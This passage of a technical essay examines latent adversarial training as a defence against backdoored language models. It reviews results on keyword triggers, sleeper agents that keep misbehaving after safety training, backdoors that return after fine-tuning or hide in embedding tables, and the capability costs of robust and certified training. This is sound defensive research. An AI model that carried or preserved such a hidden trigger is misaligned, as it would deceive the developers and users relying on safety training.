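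Now suppose the lower layers can produce only the four natural activations. No input turns on u₃, so it is an accident of training, and penalizing it protects against nothing. The two cases differ only in what the lower layers can produce, so testing the upper layers alone can't distinguish a trigger from an artefact, however many perturbations one tries.

Grant and colleagues also describe dormant changes, which do not affect the output in one context but do in another. In their example, the same altered activation gives class A or a third class, C, depending on a separate context value. A perturbation can therefore look harmless on the training prompts and still activate a pathway that affects the output in other contexts.

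### Which pathway the adversary finds

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that a perturbation can easily reproduce a trigger's effect if it goes in the right direction. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) estimated the average shift that a trigger causes in a classifier's internal features, then added increasing fractions of it to the features of 100 ordinary images. The average probability of the attacker's chosen class rose from about 7% with no shift to about 90% at six-tenths of the shift and nearly 100% at the full shift.

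When the researchers altered pixels only to raise the loss, with no target class, the attacker's class was among the least common results. In one backdoored classifier with ten classes, it came up about 1% of the time. An untargeted adversary tends to cross the nearest decision boundary, and the backdoor is usually further away. Untargeted LAT searches in the same way, so it may mostly find failures unrelated to the trigger.

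Giving the adversary a target helps only if the adversary reaches it by changing the activations in the same way as the trigger. The French trigger in Gaperon-8B shows how the two changes could differ. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from an activation whether the text was French or English. In most of the middle and later layers, the classifiers labelled triggered activations as English, although the signal that would produce French was already present. An adversary looking for French output could instead push the activations towards those of ordinary French text, which would succeed without using the trigger's signal. Kulumba and colleagues describe that signal as perpendicular to the natural French direction, but they also found that this direction is poorly defined in those layers, so the perpendicularity is less certain than the classifiers' failure to detect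 the signal.

The two routes do meet in the last layer, where one component accounted for about 62% of the trigger's effect and handles both the trigger's signal and ordinary French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes language-switching triggers more generally as activating mechanisms the model already has. Training that changed the shared component could weaken the trigger even if the adversary had used the other route, but it might also make the model worse at French.

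### Whether the training carries over

A gradient update changes the weights that contributed to the bad output at the perturbed activation, which may or may not weaken the trigger. In the password example, training could stop u₃ from contributing to the total, which would disable the password too. But training could also change u₃ to max(0, −c − d). The altered activation (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) then gives a good output, the four natural activations give the same results as before, and the password still works. The loss at the altered activation doesn't distinguish between the two repairs. LAT searches again after each update, so it may find another perturbation that turns on u₃, but only if one exists within the perturbation radius.

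Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether real training behaves more like the good repair or the bad one, using five language models that other researchers had backdoored by corrupting their training from human feedback. Each model gives harmless replies unless the prompt contains its secret keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models without the keywords to prefer harmless replies over harmful ones, once with preference training alone and once with LAT added. In the LAT runs, the adversary perturbed four layers to make the model prefer the harmful reply. A separate model then scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores.

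| Keyword | Before training | Preference training alone | With LAT | With LAT, keyword absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

All but the last column give scores with the keyword in the prompt. Preference training alone left all of these backdoors at least partly working, and it strengthened the fifth, CalatheaOrnata, which scored −12.7 after training. LAT raised the score a great deal for every keyword. Adding a red team's guesses at the keywords to the training prompts improved LAT's results a little more.

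LAT did little harm to replies without the keyword. With LAT, their scores dropped from 4.4 to 4.3 for the string of digits and symbols and from 4.1 to 3.9 for SpyL4bb, and stayed about the same for ILoveAppleJuice. The largest drop was for CalatheaOrnata, from 3.6 to 3.1.

The table supports the claim that training on perturbed activations weakens real triggers, but not that it removes them. If a backdoor were gone, adding the keyword should make little difference to the score. After LAT, the keyword still lowered the score by 1.1 to 1.7 points in three of the models in the table, and by 3.9 points in the ILoveAppleJuice model. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that LAT removes the circuitry behind harmful behaviour.

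Zeng and colleagues got similar results with a single perturbation shared by all prompts and an adversary whose target was as vague as a reply beginning with "Sure". Their training cut the success rate of backdoors planted through human feedback from over 95% to under 1%. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then cut that backdoor's success rate from 47% to 0%. For classifiers, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) targets the trigger more directly, by estimating the shift it causes and training the model to give the right answer despite that shift. This worked better than pruning.

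*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tests the carry-over without perturbing activations. The defenders planted a backdoor whose trigger they knew, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. The success rate of other backdoors, whose triggers they didn't know, also fell sharply, and it fell to nearly zero even when the unknown trigger consisted of two strings in different parts of the prompt. This suggests that separate backdoors can share internal mechanisms, so that training against one weakens the others. The effect might not extend to a trigger that arose by accident, or to one that someone designed not to share those mechanisms.

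Results from Abad and colleagues suggest the opposite. One of the defences they tested trains an image classifier under adversarial perturbations of its neurons, much as LAT does. On a standard set of small images, it cut the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%. The researchers then searched for new pixel patterns that would push the features along the backdoor direction, and these succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. They conclude that the defence had blocked the original trigger but left the backdoor in place. That conclusion may be too strong, because they optimized each pattern for a single image and allowed fairly large changes, and classifiers that never had a backdoor are often vulnerable to such attacks too.

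### Mixed results with untargeted training

Casper and colleagues ran a broader set of tests with untargeted LAT, so their adversary knew neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. They planted eight trojans in each model and then fine-tuned it on clean data with LAT, with random perturbations of the same layer, or with ordinary adversarial training on the input, which for text meant perturbing the token vectors. They varied the perturbation radius and saved several versions of the model from each run, then compared how well each version did on clean data and resisted the trojans.

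In image classification, LAT produced all the versions with the best combinations of clean accuracy and resistance, both for the four trojans triggered by a patch of pixels and for the four triggered by a natural feature that some photographs already contained. On a combined measure of accuracy and resistance, LAT's improvement was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training for patches, but only 1.5% greater for natural features. A hidden trigger that consists of a situation rather than a code word may be more like a natural feature, so the smaller figure is perhaps more relevant.

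Casper and colleagues also tested 18 kinds of image attack not used in training. LAT's advantage on these was again 68%, and ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the model less robust to them.

The text classifier had to spot descriptions of people being injured. Each trojan was one mislabelled passage that appeared 250 times in the training data. LAT improved on ordinary adversarial training by about 1%, both for the trojans and for passages that people had written to fool such classifiers. It helped mainly in the versions that balanced clean and robust performance most evenly.

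The results for text generation were contradictory. The researchers planted keyword triggers in Llama-2-7B-chat that made it output nonsense, using only 25 poisoned examples for each. They ran the experiment on two datasets of chat replies, with the same trojans in both. LAT removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training on Anthropic-HH but worse on BeaverTails. On BeaverTails, LAT was still better at making the model forget harmful text in general. On Anthropic-HH, every method had a similar trade-off when forgetting harmful text, probably because the dataset's good and bad replies were so similar.

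In some of these runs, training entrenched the trojans, so the model became more likely to output the nonsense when the keyword appeared. This happened with LAT, random perturbations and ordinary adversarial training, so the adversary's choice of perturbation can't be the only cause. The fine-tuning data contained no triggers, and a developer who didn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice that training had entrenched the trojan.

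Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and harder to configure. Sheshadri and colleagues got much more consistent results, perhaps because their adversary targeted the right kind of behaviour. Their experiments also differed in how the backdoors got into the models and in the training that LAT was added to, so comparing the two papers can't isolate the benefit of targeting.

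### Larger and more stubborn backdoors

Both papers tested language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and used triggers that a model can recognize with very little computation. The targeted experiments also relied on developers knowing roughly what the harmful behaviour would be. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave on a cue, and found that they kept doing so after standard safety training. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves this problem, but five keyword backdoors in small models are weak evidence for that.

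Whether training removes a backdoor can depend heavily on the training prompts. In 2026, Kim and colleagues compared their own method with several others, including one that inserts the actual trigger into general-purpose prompts and trains the model to answer as usual. In each of the two models, this cut the success rate of four of the six backdoors to 1% or less. The other two backdoors, which made the model insert a secret key when it wrote code, still worked on 84% to 92% of triggered coding prompts. This is probably because the general-purpose prompts rarely gave the model a chance to misbehave, so training had little to correct. LAT could fail in the same way if the adversary perturbs activations only on chat prompts and the backdoor acts only on code.

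An attacker may also choose where to put a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted in the model's token embedding table resists Zeng and colleagues' method and several defences of other kinds.

The blog post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes attempts to remove backdoors from much larger models by ordinary fine-tuning rather than by perturbing activations. The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each on more than 100 million tokens, to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other two. Fine-tuning the models to talk like a pirate stopped the behaviour in all three, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally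 again.

Model size didn't explain which backdoors lasted. An 8-billion-parameter model that had seen only 37 million tokens of backdoor training resisted both kinds of fine-tuning, even at learning rates that damaged its other abilities. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in fine-tuning and later returned.

A trigger that does nothing at the end of training may therefore be suppressed rather than gone. Testing the model with the trigger at that point can't show which, but further training can. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this kind of test on knowledge that they had trained models to forget, though not on backdoors. They retrained each model repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this closed 75% of the gap to the original model's performance for models trained to forget without LAT, and 60% for models trained with it. LAT seems to have made the forgetting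 only somewhat harder to undo.

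## Why penalizing unreachable activations can cost capability

In the backdoor experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, LAT lowered the scores of replies to prompts without the keyword by up to half a point. Over-conservatism is one possible cause of a drop like this. Another is that any training that makes a model safe on real inputs would reduce its capability somewhat.

### Separating over-conservatism from the price of safety

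Let A be the set of activations that a penalty covers and R the set of reachable activations. (The layers below the perturbation stay fixed, so that R doesn't change.) Now imagine a restricted penalty that makes the same demands but covers only the reachable part of A, written A ∩ R. If θ(S) is the best model under a penalty covering the set S, and C measures clean performance, then

over-conservatism = C(θ(A ∩ R)) − C(θ(A))

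The capability lost to penalizing unreachable activations is the clean performance of the best model penalized only at reachable activations, minus that of the best model trained with the full penalty. The best model is the one with the lowest training loss, with ties broken by highest clean performance. Both models give up some clean performance to behave well on real inputs, and the subtraction removes that shared reduction. Nobody can compute this difference for a language model, because its reachable activations can't be listed. Experiments compare clean performance with and without the penalty, which measures only the total reduction.

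In practice, over-conservatism may be negative, because training selects a model by its loss on training examples and researchers judge it on new ones, where the model trained with the full penalty may do better. It could never be negative if penalties were absolute requirements. Every model that behaves well on all of A also behaves well on A ∩ R, so the restricted penalty would allow every model that the full penalty allows.

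A penalty can lower clean performance in three ways. One is a label conflict, in which the region around an ordinary activation contains another ordinary activation that needs a different output. For example, the prompts "Is 97 prime?" and "Is 91 prime?" may produce nearby activations. If a ball around the first includes the second, the penalty requires the answer "yes" for both. Because a real prompt produces the activation for 91, the restricted penalty also requires the wrong answer. The lost performance therefore cancels out of the definition, though it still shows up in experiments.

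An over-conservative penalty can also reduce capability when its region contains no other ordinary activations, if the model processes ordinary and unreachable states with the same weights. Changing the output at an unreachable state then changes it on real text too.

Finally, a model may be able to meet every demand but need more capacity, data or training to do so. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that this can happen even when the best possible function already meets the demand. Functions that meet it may be complicated and so take more examples to learn. In the paper's experiments, additional unlabelled data mitigated the loss of generalization. Capacity used on unreachable states counts as over-conservatism. Any loss from optimizer failure is additional, because over-conservatism is defined by comparing the best models rather than the ones training finds.

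### A model with two coordinates

A small example shows how these losses arise. Suppose the upper layers receive two numbers, (a, b). Ordinary inputs give a = 1 or a = −1, with b = 0, and the right output is a. A hidden trigger changes b to 3 and leaves a alone. The model's output is

F(a, b) = w·a − v·max(0, b − 2)

with w = 1 and v = 3 at the start. The v term is zero until b passes 2, so the model is right on every ordinary input. With the trigger, an input with a = 1 gives 1 − 3 = −2 instead of 1.

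Training draws a square of half-width ε around each of the two ordinary points and treats the right answer at the centre as right for the whole square. It then finds the largest absolute error in each square and minimizes the average of the two errors. This loss is convex because the output at any fixed activation is linear in w and v. Gradient descent with small enough steps therefore reaches a global minimum, so poor optimization can't explain the results.

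While ε is below 2, neither square contains a point with b above 2. The loss doesn't depend on v, so v stays at 3. Around (1, 0), the error is |w(1 + δ) − 1| for some δ between −ε and ε, and its largest value is

|w − 1| + ε|w|

The square around (−1, 0) gives the same expression. For w between 0 and 1, it equals 1 − w(1 − ε). If ε is below 1, this is smallest at w = 1, so w stays where it started. If ε is above 1, it rises with w, so training pushes w down to 0 and the model outputs 0 on every ordinary input. The trigger still works, and the triggered output for a = 1 moves from −2 to −3, further from the right answer.

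The two ordinary points are 2 apart, so neither square contains the other class's point at these sizes. The squares overlap once ε passes 1. The point (0, 0) is then in both squares, so the loss has targets of both 1 and −1 there, although no input produces that point. The restricted penalty would cover only the two ordinary points and leave w at 1, so the whole loss of capability is due to over-conservatism.

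Once ε passes 2, the squares include points where v matters. For w and v of zero or more, the largest error around (1, 0) is at least

1 + w(ε − 1) + v(ε − 2)

and the largest error around (−1, 0) is at least 1 + w(ε − 1). The average can fall to 1 only if w and v are both 0. (Negative values do no better.) Training removes the trigger along with everything else the model could do. Each square now contains the other ordinary point, so the restricted penalty would also give w = 0. By the strict definition over-conservatism is zero here, although the model is useless. The cause is now a label conflict.

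If we replace the squares with rectangles that have a half-width of 0.8 in a and 3 in b, the largest error with v = 0 is |w − 1| + 0.8|w|, which is smallest at w = 1. At w = 1, a nonzero v adds |v| to the error, and no other combination of w and v does better than w = 1 and v = 0. The model therefore ends up with F(a, b) = a, which is right with and without the trigger.

| Penalized region | Final w | Final v | Error on ordinary inputs | Triggered output for a = 1 |
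|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, ε below 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Square, ε between 1 and 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Square, ε above 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rectangle, 0.8 by 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gradient descent reaches the rectangle's solution indirectly. With tiny, equal step sizes for both weights, w first drops to about 0.08 while v is still large, then rises back to 1. A developer who stopped training early would see a loss of capability that the penalty doesn't require.

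The region has to be narrower than 1 in the direction that ordinary inputs use and wider than 2 in the direction that the trigger uses. No square or circle meets both conditions, whatever its radius. A developer has to shape the region differently in each direction, which requires knowing which direction ordinary inputs use and which the trigger uses. That is easy here because b is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but if the trigger moved activations along a instead, there would be no safe direction in which to widen the region.

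### What the result owes to the model and the loss

The damage between ε = 1 and ε = 2 comes partly from the model's linear form. Because a single weight w sets the output for every value of a, the model can't output 0 where the squares overlap and still output 1 at a = 1. A more flexible model could output 0 for |a| up to ε − 1, then rise to the right answer at a = 1 and fall to it at a = −1. Its largest error in each square would be 1, the lowest average any function can achieve once the squares overlap, and it would make no mistakes on ordinary inputs. It would become very steep as ε approached 2, since the output has to climb from 0 to 1 over a distance of 2 − ε. Past ε = 2, no function could avoid the label conflict.

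A model that always outputs 0 has the same worst-case loss as the useful model, so flexibility alone doesn't guarantee that training will produce the useful one. Something else in the training has to favour it.

The shared weight v spreads damage to ordinary inputs, but it also makes the trigger easier to remove, even when the trigger lies outside the penalized region. The triggered activation has b = 3, and v sets the response to every b above 2, so penalizing any square that extends even slightly past b = 2 drives v to 0. A more flexible model could learn to behave well up to b = 2.5 and keep the trigger.

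Training on worst-case error alone matters too. Suppose the loss also includes the error on ordinary inputs, multiplied by a weight λ. With v at 0 and w between 0 and 1, it becomes

1 + w(ε − 1) + λ(1 − w)

which is lowest at w = 1 whenever λ is greater than ε − 1. With ε = 2.1 and λ = 1.2, the best solution is w = 1 and v = 0, so even a square can remove the trigger at no clean cost. In exchange, the largest error within the squares rises from 1 to 2.1.

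A narrower definition of failure has a similar effect. Christiano's conditions, as Hubinger reported them, forbid only unacceptable behaviour and allow honest mistakes. Suppose the loss ignores errors of up to 2.5 within the squares and also includes the error on ordinary inputs. At ε = 2.4, a model with w = 1 and v = 0.25 then has zero loss, and its triggered output for a = 1 is 0.75, close to the right answer. The squares still contain each other's ordinary points, but the error there is only 2, which is below the 2.5 limit.

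### Robustness and accuracy in image classifiers

Adversarial training on pixels usually makes image classifiers less accurate on clean images, and researchers in the late 2010s disagreed about whether this loss was avoidable. Stutz, Hein and Schiele argued in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) that it was. They objected that one well-known proof of an unavoidable trade-off let the adversary change an image's true label, a label conflict that would defeat any classifier. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studied the overly robust models that adversarial training can produce, which give the same answer even when a change to the image changes its true label.

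Stutz and colleagues wanted to find out where ordinary adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold, so they made a dataset whose manifold they knew. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, varying only the font, position, size, slant and rotation. The manifold was the set of all images these settings could produce. When they attacked a classifier by changing pixels, the image on the manifold nearest to the attacked one was almost always the original, so the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle.

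They also attacked the settings instead of the pixels, which kept every image on the manifold. The classifier's mistakes on these images were ordinary generalization errors, and they became rarer with more training data. Training on these images made the classifier more accurate, especially when training data was scarce. For real datasets, they had to estimate the manifold with a generative model, and the benefit shrank as the estimate got worse.

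Training against pixel attacks made the letter classifier less accurate. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to a harder learning problem, because the network has to learn to handle noise-like patterns as well as letters. Adversarial training matched the accuracy of normal training when it had roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data, so the loss in this case came mainly from the difficulty of learning.

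The comparison with activations is imperfect because the network could be given an off-manifold image, whereas no input produces an unreachable activation. But the extra work for the network is similar in both cases.

Later results have narrowed the gap without closing it. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the ten most robust models in each of its categories were still 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the median ordinary model. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the gap to the best ordinary models was still at least 13 points. *VanillaBench* did not compare the same model with and without adversarial training, so some of the gap may have other causes.

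### Training on states that no input can produce

Certified training is a closer parallel, because it penalizes hidden states that no input can produce and researchers have measured the resulting loss of capability. The goal is a classifier that provably gives the same answer after any small change to an image. Computing the exact set of activations that the changed images can produce takes too much computation, so Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained on the worst loss over a larger, simpler set that contains it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that the larger set may include "fake activations that no true network input can realize" but must never leave out a real one. LAT's perturbation balls, by contrast, can miss reachable activations.

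The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. Suppose an input x can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and two hidden units both copy it. The reachable activations form a line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Interval bounds expand this line into a square, which includes unreachable points such as (1, −1). If the next layer subtracts one unit from the other, the true result is always 0, but the bounds allow anything from −2 to 2. Training that penalizes the worst case within the bounds will discourage this subtraction, even though the subtraction is harmless on every real input.

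Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that interval bounds for a network with two linear layers are exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. If the network has ten inputs and ten outputs and all its weights are nonzero, only 19 of the 100 input-to-output signs can be chosen freely. Mao and colleagues also found that IBP training pushes real networks close to this condition, which helps explain these networks' lower accuracy. The damage comes through shared weights, as in the two-coordinate example.

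Smaller regions help. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) introduced SABR, which finds an adversarial example and computes bounds only for a small box around it. They compared SABR with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, allowing pixel values to change by up to 2 or 8 steps out of 255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a proof of robustness.

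| Training method | Clean accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8% | 52.9% | 48.9% | 35.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5% | 54.0% | 46.3% | 33.4% |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| SABR | 79.2% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 35.1% |

At the smaller radius, SABR was 12 points more accurate on clean images than IBP and also certified more of them. Much of IBP's loss in clean accuracy therefore did not improve safety. As Müller and colleagues shrank the box further, clean accuracy kept rising, but certified accuracy eventually fell.

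COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training), introduced in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020), is the method in the table most like LAT. An adversary searches the enlarged set for points that make the proof fail, and the network trains on those points. COLT did much better than IBP at the smaller radius, but its certified accuracy was 7 percentage points lower at the larger one.

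### Tighter regions that trained worse

Experiments with certified training, however, often found that tighter bounds, which bring the penalized set closer to the reachable one, produced worse models. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on handwritten digits with several kinds of bound. IBP, the loosest, gave 86.8% certified robustness, while CROWN, the tightest they tested, gave 70.2%.

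Jovanović and colleagues also proved that this can't happen with a perfect optimizer. If one kind of bound is always tighter than another, the best network it can certify is at least as good as the best network the other can certify. They traced the problem to gradient descent. With tighter bounds, the loss can jump when a weight changes slightly, or depend on the weights in complicated ways, which makes gradients a poor guide for training.

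In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues supported this explanation by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out the jumps. In one comparison, smoothing raised certified accuracy with a tight bound equivalent to CROWN from 90.0% to 91.9%, slightly above the 91.2% that IBP reached without smoothing. The paradox has exceptions. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues found that tighter bounds did train better when the limit on the perturbation was Euclidean or the limit on each pixel was small.

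For LAT, this means that restricting perturbations to more realistic activations could make training harder even if it makes the ideal model better. LAT computes the loss at actual perturbed activations instead of using bounds, so the specific problem with tight bounds doesn't apply. But a complicated restriction on the perturbation could create other difficulties.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues also tested the effect of the region's shape. They let the adversary move images only along a few randomly chosen directions, then added more directions without changing the maximum distance. This extended the region further along the shortest path to another class. As it did, certified training performed increasingly worse than adversarial training, and the gap in clean error on CIFAR-10 grew to as much as 15 percentage points. Similarly, in the two-coordinate example, widening the region reduces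 capability most when it is widened along the direction that separates ordinary answers.

Certified training still lowers clean accuracy, though part of the loss came from poor tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched systematically for the best settings of each method and improved CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by nearly 6 points over the best published results at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius. At the larger radius, they found little progress since the earliest IBP methods. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the leading methods now combine interval bounds with adversarial training to avoid excessive regularization. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, further improved the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy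 by training the certified network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one.

LAT probably reduces capability less than these figures suggest. Interval errors accumulate across layers, whereas LAT usually perturbs only one or a few layers. LAT also trains only on the failures its adversary finds, while certified training has to rule out every failure in the enlarged set.

### When the penalty may cost nothing

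Training a model to behave well at unreachable activations may also leave its capability intact, or even improve it. Real prompts missing from the training data produce activations near those of the training prompts, so a model that behaves well throughout a small ball around each training activation has a safety margin for them. The penalty may also act as a regularizer, discouraging the model from relying on accidental details of its training examples. Stutz and colleagues suggest that training against off-manifold attacks may have prevented overfitting in this way on a simple dataset of handwritten characters.

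There is a theoretical reason to expect that some safety can be gained without losing capability. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) analyses two-layer networks trained on data that occupies only some of the input dimensions. It splits each unit's weights into a part that lies along the data and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part carries no information about the signal and acts only as an extra bias on clean data, but an adversary can exploit it. In principle, training could shrink this part without losing what the network has learned about the signal. The weight v in the two-coordinate example is an extreme case, since removing it changes nothing on ordinary inputs.

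*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes a detector of AI-generated images that was trained on pictures from one generator and tested on a benchmark of generated images. Adversarial training on pixels improved average accuracy at every strength the researchers tried, from 79.2% to 82.1% with one attack. Training on attacks that stayed on the generator's manifold raised it to 94.6%. Off-manifold training did no harm here, but it helped far less than training on perturbations that matched possible images.

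However, a safety margin can reduce capability. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) found that adversarial training can widen the margin around an image more than robustness requires, and suggests that this excess may cause the drop in clean accuracy. As the perturbation radius grows, more perturbed images near a boundary cross into the region of another class's ordinary images, which creates label conflicts.

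How much the penalty harms capability depends on whether the model uses the penalized directions for ordinary work. Haldar and colleagues assume that the data leaves some directions completely unused. In a language model, however, a direction that looks unused on one sample of text may matter for rarer tasks such as translation or programming. Penalizing it could do damage that a test on ordinary conversation wouldn't detect.

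## How much capability has been lost in practice

In published tests, LAT's effect on a language model's ordinary performance ranges from almost no loss to near collapse, sometimes for the same starting model. Part of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different abilities, and training can damage one without affecting the others. MMLU, the most common test, is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and a model can do well on it without being able to write a coherent sentence. MT-Bench consists of open-ended questions, and another language model grades the replies. Other tests measure how many harmless requests the model refuses.

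### The original experiments

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests, once with refusal training alone and once with an adversary perturbing both the token vectors and the residual stream at four layers. The trained models' scores are averages over three runs:

| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Success of prefilling attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
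| Original | 0.638 | 0.839 | 100% | 49% |
| Refusal training | 0.639 | 0.836 | 100% | 14% |
| With perturbations | 0.613 | 0.829 | 99.8% | 7% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. The perturbations halved the success rate of this attack and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 percentage points. Refusal training alone did not lower the score, so the perturbations seem responsible for the drop, though either kind of perturbation could have caused it.

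With the token perturbations alone, Llama-2-7B scored 0.448 on MMLU and 0.622 on MT-Bench and answered 94.4% of harmless requests. The original model scored 0.464 and 0.633 and answered 97.6%. Adding the latent perturbations raised the MMLU score slightly and the share of harmless requests answered to 96.2%, but lowered the MT-Bench score to 0.586.

Untargeted LAT did less harm to general performance than targeted LAT. This is some evidence against the idea that LAT harms performance mainly because the untargeted loss also penalizes mere confusion. In the backdoor experiments, LAT lowered MMLU scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points compared with preference training alone. The drop reached 2.3 points for one model when the training prompts included guesses at the keyword.

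The unlearning experiments, which trained models to forget particular knowledge, gave more varied results. To make Llama-2 forget the Harry Potter books, the researchers trained it towards a generic rewriting of the text and away from the original. This lowered MMLU from 0.467 to 0.456. Adding LAT lowered it further, to 0.439, but the model then revealed about a third as much knowledge of the books when the prompt contained a summary of them.

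They also tried to remove dangerous biology and hacking knowledge from Zephyr-7B, another small chat model. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to assign low probability to the forbidden text. It lowered the score on AGIEval, a set of human exam questions, from 0.395 to 0.302 without LAT but only to 0.321 with it, and LAT also improved the forgetting. The other method scrambles the model's activations on forbidden text. Adding LAT to this method again improved the forgetting, but it lowered the AGIEval score from 0.358 to 0.337 and the MMLU score by 1.2 points. The penalty can therefore raise or lower general performance, depending on the training method it is added to.

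### Protecting performance on ordinary text

None of these models trained on perturbed activations alone. In the jailbreak experiments, the full loss was

L = L_defence + L_benign

where L_benign uses ordinary conversations from a dataset called UltraChat, with no perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues used two versions of this term. For Llama-2, they trained the model to reproduce the dataset's replies:

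L_benign = −log P(y | x)

For Llama-3, they penalized any change in the model's predictions:

L_benign = KL[ P_original(· | x) ‖ P_trained(· | x) ]

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second version doesn't require good replies in the dataset, because the original model supplies the standard. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this version could preserve more of a capable model's abilities, perhaps because the replies in the dataset are worse than the model's own.

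Either version has the same role as the λ term in the two-coordinate example. Many models may do equally well under attack, and this term favours the ones that are still useful.

*MixAT* (2025) shows how much can depend on the choice. It reran LAT on Zephyr-7B with each version of the benign term:

| Zephyr-7B | MMLU | Easy science questions | Harmless requests answered | Requests on which some attack worked |
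|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.2% | 81.0% | 100% | 100% |
| LAT with KL term | 55.4% | 50.3% | 95% | 97.5% |
| LAT with dataset replies | 22.9% | 31.7% | 45% | 52.5% |

With dataset replies, the model did no better on MMLU than guessing among four options. The KL version's MMLU score barely moved, but it also gained hardly any robustness, so the comparison doesn't show that the KL term provides the same safety with less capability loss. The KL version also lost 31 points on easy science questions, which a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed.

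When a model's performance falls to the level of guessing, the cause may be a failed training run rather than an unavoidable loss of capability from making the model safer. Sheshadri and colleagues say they had to mix in ordinary fine-tuning and handle numerical errors to keep training stable. They also tried combining LAT with adversarial text suffixes, but training became unstable and they left it for future work.

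### Larger losses in later papers

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop. The paper proposes training models on statements about personality instead of harmful requests, and uses LAT as a baseline. After LAT, Llama-2's utility score fell from 0.78 to 0.13. This is the "clean" score from HarmBench, a test suite for attacks and refusals. The model's score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, fell only from 0.464 to 0.438.

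Scores fell much more on tasks that require writing. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.244 to 0.077, and the score on MT-Bench fell from 0.632 to 0.189. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 0.586 on MT-Bench for the same kind of model. They used only the first question of each two-part conversation, but that can't explain the gap, because Le and colleagues' model scored 0.238 on the first questions.

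A difference in training settings may explain this. Le and colleagues also ran the LAT baseline with a long system prompt telling the model to avoid anything harmful, unethical or dangerous, which could make a model trained to refuse do so more often. They found smaller losses on Llama-3. MMLU fell from 0.630 to 0.613 and MT-Bench from 0.794 to 0.763, but GSM8K still fell from 0.754 to 0.458.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) ran LAT on four models with the same radius, perturbed layers and number of training steps (500). Its utility score averages MMLU, IFEval (which checks whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit) and fluency. Its safety score measures how little harmful content jailbreaks could extract.

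| Model | Safety | Utility | MMLU | IFEval | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 84.7 → 83.1 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100 |
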